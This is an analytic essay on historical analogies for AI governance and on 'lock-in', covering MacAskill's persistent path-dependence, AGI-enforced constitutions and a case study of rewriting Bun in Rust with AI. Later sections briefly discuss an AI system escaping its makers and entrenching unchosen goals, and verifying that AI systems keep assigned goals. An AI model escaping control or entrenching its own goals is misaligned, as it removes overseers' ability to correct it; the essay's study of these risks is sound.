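In April 1993, CERN, the European physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee had invented the World Wide Web, let everyone use its Web software for free. The European Union adopted a data protection law in 1995. In 1996, the US Congress made it a crime to expose children to indecent material online, but the Supreme Court struck down the main provisions the following year. The same legislation contained Section 230, which stops people from suing a website as the publisher of what its users post. In 1997, the Clinton administration announced that the private sector should lead. American websites' freedom was therefore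 partly a choice by lawmakers and judges, and Congress had also voted for a much stricter rule. Capoccia and Kelemen want researchers to include near misses like this one.

The internet fits the pattern of late regulation in some respects. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks they create, began to apply to them in August 2023, 30 years after CERN put the web's software in the public domain. AI regulation came sooner. The European Union's first duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT and 13 years after the deep learning breakthrough of 2012. These rules may turn out to be weak or badly enforced, but they came earlier than the analogy would predict.

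Leading AI models are also less open than the early internet was. Engineers published the internet's protocols, and anyone with a cheap computer could start a new service without asking permission. Training a leading AI model is very expensive, and the companies that can afford it keep their methods secret. Open-weight models are more like the early internet, but mistakes with them are harder to fix. A website's owner can correct a fault for all its visitors at once, while a developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Waiting to learn from mistakes works better when people can repair the damage, which supports Vermeer's recommendation to use the internet's rules only for AI with minimal risks.

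Section 230 provides the best lesson for AI. In the more than 30 years it has been in force, Congress has narrowed it significantly only once, in 2018, to deal with sex trafficking. Companies built services that depended on it and then defended it, an example of the increasing returns Pierson describes. It also survived partly because Congress disagreed about what should replace it. An early decision about who is liable for harm from AI may therefore last for decades, and an exemption from liability can become just as entrenched as a duty.

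### What a short record cannot tell

Each of these three comparisons relies on one history. Suppose a researcher finds ten cases comparable to a proposed AI treaty, three of which succeeded. Her best estimate of the success rate is 30 per cent, but the exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. She would see three or more successes about one time in forty if the true rate were 7 per cent, and three or fewer about as rarely if it were 65 per cent. For a single failed case, such as the Baruch Plan, the interval runs from 0 to 97.5 per cent.

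These intervals assume that the cases are independent and that the researcher did not choose them for their outcomes. Suppose 10 of 100 attempts succeeded. If historians recorded every success but only a quarter of the failures, the researcher would find 10 successes and about 22 failures. The success rate would seem to be 31 per cent, about three times the true figure, and collecting more cases from the same histories would not correct it. Cases also provide less evidence when some were copied from others, as when American states took their AI definitions from California, than the same number of independent cases would.

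A similar calculation applies to norms. If a norm has the same chance *p* of collapsing each year, the chance that it lasts *n* years is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest yearly chance of collapse that is compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a norm that has lasted *n* years.

| Years without a collapse | Highest compatible yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting ten more years at that rate |
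|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Almost none |
| 3 | 63% | Less than 0.01% |
| 10 | 26% | 5% |
| 30 | 10% | 37% |

These are upper limits, not estimates. A norm that has lasted three years may be almost unbreakable, or it may be likely to collapse next year, and we can't tell which from its age alone. The practice of publishing safety frameworks is only a little over three years old.

The calculation also assumes that the chance of collapse stays the same every year. This is a poor assumption for AI, though it may be roughly true of driving on the right in Sweden. As models become more capable, a company can gain more by breaking a rule that holds it back, and by METR's measure the length of task that models can complete has recently been doubling within months. Suppose a norm's chance of collapse is 5 per cent in its first year and doubles every year after that. The norm has a 68 per cent chance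 of surviving the first three years, but if it does, it has only a 12 per cent chance of surviving the next two. The risk can also fall, as it probably did for safety frameworks when California began to require them by law.

### Why compare at all?

*Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (Windows on Theory, 2023) argues that modern AI is fundamentally new and that we understand it too poorly to draw confident analogies. This is a good reply to anyone who claims that AI is just like some earlier technology. But an official deciding whether to sign a treaty or postpone a law must still forecast what will happen, and without any comparisons, she has little to go on but intuition.

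Some evidence suggests that systematic comparisons with past cases predict better than intuition. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong asked experts to predict decisions in eight conflicts, such as industrial disputes. Experts who relied on their own judgement were right 32 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. Others listed similar past cases, rated their similarity and recorded their outcomes. The forecasts that the researchers derived from these answers were right 46 per cent of the time, or 60 per cent for experts who could think of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one. But those experts may simply have known more, and the conflicts were much more familiar than advanced AI.

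Forecasters can also compare several imperfect cases to correct for the flaws in each. The United States passed its Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, a year after the public learned of the bomb, while Europe took decades to impose broad duties on internet platforms. A forecaster who knew only one of these histories might be confident about when AI laws would come, but knowing both would force her to give a wide range and ask why they differed. The American government already owned the bomb, and the destruction of Hiroshima was widely known, whereas the harms of the internet were scattered and slow to appear. She could then check which of these conditions apply to AI instead of asking whether AI resembles the bomb or the internet overall.

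Hatz offers another defence, that an analogy can be useful even when the cases differ greatly. It may supply concepts or show why a policy that worked before would fail now. It can also make an ambitious proposal easier to take seriously. The Baruch Plan, for example, shows that a great power once officially offered to give up its most powerful weapon. These uses are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they don't make a forecast more accurate, since almost any comparison, even a bad one, can stimulate the imagination.

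### Choosing cases and testing them

A researcher should decide what counts as a comparable case before looking at how the cases turned out. She might include every technology since 1900 for which at least two great powers formally discussed international control. Zaidi and Dafoe mention some candidates, including aviation, chemical and biological weapons, telecommunications and the internet, and they call aviation the next best analogy after nuclear weapons. They chose the nuclear case because it was so relevant, which makes sense in a study of how officials reason, but estimating how often control succeeds requires the less dramatic cases too.

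People already know how the famous cases ended, so it helps to divide the work. One person can choose the cases by the written rule, another can judge how similar they are from descriptions that omit the ending, and a third can record the outcomes. Green and Armstrong also divided the work, by not letting their experts turn the cases into a forecast themselves.

For each case, the researcher should then write down the steps that led to the outcome and check whether AI could follow the same steps. Checking a lesson against more than one possible future also helps. RAND's *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* describes a workshop that gave participants three historical case studies and two imagined societies of 2045, one much less centralised than the other. A lesson about inspecting a few large data centres might be useful if a handful of companies still dominate AI, but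 useless if people can run dangerous models at home.

Finally, she should say in advance what evidence would make her give up the comparison. The nuclear analogy would be much weaker if rival governments agreed to inspections of their data centres while one of them was still clearly ahead. The best test of the electricity analogy is to compare companies that have reorganised their work around AI with similar companies that have only added it to their existing routines. If both groups gain equally, the history of factory electrification is no longer a reason to expect a long delay.

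## Could advanced AI make later change much harder?

Forecasts based on history usually assume that societies will keep changing for the same reasons as before. Rulers die, their successors want different things, and rival societies invade or overtake existing ones. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues that AI could remove these causes of change. Decisions people make this century might then affect the rest of history.

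MacAskill responds to the objection that the effects of anything we do now will eventually fade. People who make this objection often treat human extinction as the only exception. He looks for others, which must meet three conditions: the event could easily have gone differently, its effects should last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and its outcome should change how good or bad we expect the distant future to be. Stephenson's railway gauge meets the first condition, but it would fail the third even if it lasted for ever, because nobody expects it to make the distant future better or worse.

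MacAskill also doubts that extinction is so different from other events. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. The case for preventing extinction would then depend partly on predicting that humans would build a better future than that species would.

MacAskill's personal estimate is that the expected variance in the future's value, meaning how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to things other than extinction or AI systems taking power from humans. Page's same-colour urn gives a sense of scale. It starts with one maroon ball and one brown, and maroon's long-run share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The first draw cuts the expected variance of that share by exactly a third, and if it is maroon,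 the chance that maroon ends up with the majority rises from 50 to 75 per cent. That is a lot of influence for a single draw or a single century, but it leaves most of the outcome open.

### What could stop societies from changing

The table sets out the causes of change that MacAskill thinks advanced AI could weaken or remove.

| What has changed societies | How advanced AI might prevent it |
|---|---|
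| Rulers die | They live much longer, or leave digital copies of themselves in charge |
| The next generation has different values | People choose the values of the AI systems, and perhaps the children, that succeed them |
| People change their minds | They alter their own minds so that a belief cannot change |
| Inventions upset the balance of power | Discovery slows because people have already found most of what there is to find |
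| Leaders make mistakes or suffer disasters | AI advisers foresee the problem |
| Other countries compete or invade | One power dominates, or defence becomes much easier than attack |

MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. A dictator could also design a population content with the regime, and would then not need to watch people for signs of rebellion.

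Something similar could happen without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral views improve in the same way, a society that designed its successors to share its current views might end its moral progress, even with good intentions.

A ruler would not need all of this technology at once. MacAskill describes leaders of a world government who can secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and use those 20 to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast their risk of losing power falls from one stage to the next. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per stage and the stages keep doubling in length, they have about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, or more than 10,000 years, but they are certain to lose power eventually.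 If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves with each stage, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

### How to keep a constitution for ever

MacAskill takes his account of AI-enforced institutions from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), a paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.

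Suppose that one government dominates the world and wants to keep its constitution permanently. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. It gives the AGI the power to do this, either by letting it run the country or by building all military and police robots to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. Those robots also stop anyone from building forces that are not loyal to the constitution. The government stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places, and occasionally runs an original copy to check that newer versions that have kept learning still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this check to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

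Keeping copies protects well against accidents. If each of five copies had an independent 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in a given year, the chance of losing all five that year would be one in ten billion. Copies protect less well against sabotage, because a rebel who managed to reach one might also reach the others.

Checking against an original copy has a different weakness. The copy would know nothing about events since its training, so somebody would have to brief it, much as somebody would have to explain phones at length to James Madison before he could say whether the police may search one. Whoever briefed the copy could influence its ruling.

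Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty. Each would have to verify that the other's military and police AI systems were loyal to the treaty, which would require researchers to get much better at reading a model's goals from its weights.

### Two meanings of lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a feature of the world locks in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Economists use "lock-in" to mean a state in which no single user gains by switching.

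A dictator who could change the law tomorrow but never will faces no switching cost, so an economist would not call him locked in, yet we can predict what the law will be. MacAskill regards cases like this as central, which is one reason he finds "lock-in" an awkward term and prefers "persistent path-dependence". A locked-in future can also keep changing. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might later change a great deal, but which country had won could still affect how well things went.

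The remedies also differ, since a subsidy or a shared date for switching can free users stuck with a poor technology but would not persuade a ruler who wants things to stay as they are. AI-enforced lock-in is closer to the political power that Pierson describes than to increasing returns. David says an outside shock can end economic lock-in, but MacAskill expects advanced technology to make such shocks rare.

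A drawback of defining lock-in by uncertainty is that uncertainty can also fall because we learn something. If astronomers found that a large asteroid was going to miss the Earth, the future would become more predictable, though nobody had changed it. MacAskill's condition that the event could easily have gone differently excludes such cases, at least if the asteroid was always going to miss. The definition also doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable", and MacAskill accepts that no clear line separates lock-in from other path dependence. In *Here Are The Pathways*, a researcher who started an organisation to study lock-in admits that even a precise definition is "extremely hard to operationalise".

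### Could anyone hold values fixed?

The economist Robin Hanson raised the main objections in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson argued that immortality does not produce stable values. Companies, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change. Software can also last indefinitely, but programmers keep changing it, and it stops working properly as the systems around it change. Hanson added that immortality does not let anyone take over the world, since many immortal beings could go on competing. He concluded that MacAskill's argument requires one AI system to rapidly outgrow everyone else, and he doubted that this would happen.

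The 2025 essay partly answers each point. An AI system, unlike a city, could have an original copy of itself to consult when its values begin to drift. Values could also last without a single ruler if defence became so much easier than attack that every group could keep what it had. MacAskill thinks this might happen once people settle other star systems, because the first owners could hold them indefinitely.

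The reply about drift assumes that people can give an AI system a goal and confirm that the system has kept it. They cannot yet do this reliably, as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra showed. A ruler who wanted AI to enforce a constitution for a thousand years would need far better control. But poor control could also make later change harder, because an AI system that escaped its makers might entrench goals that nobody had chosen.

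Some people who take lock-in seriously also think the case for it is thin. Holden Karnofsky argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might make societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no detailed technical report supported it, only some informal notes by Riedel. Riedel's later paper with Finnveden and Shulman filled part of the gap. But nobody can test a claim about billions of years, and there is no past example of a society that stopped changing.

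MacAskill's conclusion also depends on what AGI would do to the economy. He cites forecasts from the website Metaculus, which at the time put the chance of AGI at 77 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. He also thinks it more likely than not that advanced AI would make technology and industry grow explosively. Such growth would let a country turn a small lead into a decisive one, and many of the technologies in the table would arrive within years or decades of one another.

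The probabilities of these steps multiply. Someone who puts AGI this century at 90 per cent, explosive growth after it at 60 per cent, and lasting lock-in after that at 50 per cent should put lock-in by this route at 27 per cent. Someone who agrees about AGI but puts each of the other two steps at 20 per cent should put it at less than 4 per cent. Rapid progress in AI since 2024 is evidence for AGI this century, but it is much weaker evidence about the other two steps.

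People might also resist before any ruler had the necessary technology. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises two accounts of how AI could slowly undermine human institutions, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that both include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that would slow it down, and that they leave out how people interpret a new technology and organise for or against it. He also expects that fear of very powerful AI could disrupt society before such AI exists.

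Jedlička lists path dependence as one of the missing mechanisms. He argues that early choices about training data, safety rules and whether to release weights may leave "foundational imprints" on later models. Because America, Europe and China began with different institutions, he expects AI to develop differently in each, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely. But such imprints would also support MacAskill's view that the present matters so much.

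Part of Jedlička's criticism applies to MacAskill's essay, although Jedlička was not writing about it and the essay does discuss motives and politics. MacAskill explains in detail how rulers could entrench themselves and gives much less space to how others would react. However, Jedlička shows that resistance is likely, not that it would succeed. He acknowledges that the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811–12 often had little lasting effect. Strikes have worked because employers needed workers, and many revolutions have succeeded because soldiers refused to shoot. Machines that replaced workers and soldiers would leave protesters with much less power, so resistance has its best chance before that happens.

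### Half a million lines in 11 days

AI is already weakening one kind of lock-in. Developers download Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig. By 2026, he was tired of fixing crashes and leaks caused by errors in handling memory, many of which another language, Rust, would detect before the program ran. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to translate it, with no time for other improvements. He says the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the bugs one at a time.

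Sumner instead used an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. He spent about three hours working out with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of the model worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and at least two others looked for mistakes. The first full attempt to compile the result produced about 16,000 errors, which were divided among the copies. Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks, were written in a third language, so they worked on both the old and new versions. Sumner adopted the new version after 11 days, when it passed every test. At Anthropic's usual prices, the computing would have cost about $165,000.

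Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and had an interest in the project's success. The programmer Simon Willison has provided some outside confirmation that the result works. In July, he found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that the new version was already running on millions of devices (Willison, 2026).

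Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, is less impressed. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why tests that had missed so many bugs in the Zig version should be enough for a million lines of code that no person had fully reviewed. He also says some of the improvements Sumner reports, such as the smaller program, came from work that could have been done in Zig. Kelley is right that the tests were not enough, because Sumner lists 19 faults the translation introduced, all now fixed. But Sumner also reports that the new version fixes 128 faults in the old one, and his team could hardly have found that out without making the switch.

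Willison also quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who said that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN" and increasingly are not, and that Rust was now just as expendable. Easier switching makes a reset faster, but it also makes the next reset easier, so we should expect choices to be replaced sooner as they become quicker to implement.

AI can do much of the work of switching, but people still have to want to switch, often at the same time. Bun was an unusually easy case because one company owned the code and the tests defined what the program had to do. Users could keep their own programs, so they did not have to agree to anything. AI would help much less with IPv6, because thousands of companies would still have to decide to adopt it. Similarly, AI could draft a new recruitment procedure for an organisation in minutes, but the staff would still have to trust it and learn to use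 it.

It may also replace one dependence with another. Sumner says that his team can still follow the code because it closely resembles the original. If a company let AI rewrite its software until no employee understood it, the company could easily change programming languages but would have trouble changing AI suppliers.

Easier switching is therefore consistent with MacAskill's argument. A government whose officials were AI systems could replace its procedures overnight, without retraining anyone or overcoming their objections. Retraining and objections slow down reformers, but they also slow down a leader who is trying to seize power.

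### Rules that expire

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), a companion essay, MacAskill suggests having major new laws and institutions expire on a set date unless people renew them. He thinks this would be especially useful for questions we don't yet know how to answer, such as what rights AI systems should have and who should own resources in space. He stresses that he has not examined his proposals deeply and that some may be harmful.

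The idea is old. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison in 1789 that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Madison replied that people would not know what their property was worth as the deadline approached, and that rival groups would fight over what came next.

MacAskill's best example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

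An expiry date does not guarantee that anyone will reconsider the rule. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. By the time a rule comes up for renewal, agencies and companies have adapted to it, which makes it harder to drop, an example of Pierson's increasing returns. An expiry date works better if the rule lapses automatically and if the people who benefit from it do not control the vote on renewal.

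Twenty years might also be far too long if AI speeds up other changes. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. Suppose a law expires once the total AI computing done worldwide since it took effect reaches 1,000 times the first year's amount. If annual computing doubles every year, the law will expire in its tenth year, and if it quadruples, in its sixth. But somebody would have to measure the computing, and people who wanted to keep the law would have a reason to undercount.

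Other proposals would delay the decisions themselves. MacAskill suggests postponing the large-scale use of resources in space and slowing AI development when it is moving fastest. He recognises that China might not slow down if the United States did. But he thinks leaders in both countries would dislike an economy that doubled every six months. He also thinks each country would notice if the other sped up, so both might cooperate for fear of losing the other's cooperation later.

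These proposals would also limit future choices. In an earlier book, MacAskill called this the "lock-in paradox", since we may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates the danger, because any authority strong enough to make the whole world wait, or to limit competition between nations, would also be strong enough to impose its own values. He expects values to converge faster under such an authority than under open competition. MacAskill's companion essay accepts part of this argument, warning that putting one country or project in charge of advanced AI could lead to autocracy. It favours dividing power among several companies or democratic countries.

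Hanson's objection is much stronger against a world authority than against expiry dates. A parliament can put an expiry date in an ordinary law without creating any new power, and its successors can renew the law if they like it. But expiry dates are least reliable where they matter most, because a ruler who controls the army can ignore them. *On the prospects of longtermism*, a reply to MacAskill in *Bioethics*, gives a reason to expect rulers to do so. It accepts that values could lock in, but argues that concern for the distant future probably won't be one of them as long as people favour themselves and those close to them.

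In principle, a government could use AGI to end a constitution on a set date as well as to preserve it. It could train the AGI to enforce the constitution for 20 years and then obey whatever replaced it after a free vote. Citizens would have to trust the AGI to recognise a free vote and give up its power afterwards, and they would need a way to check that it would do both before they handed over the army.
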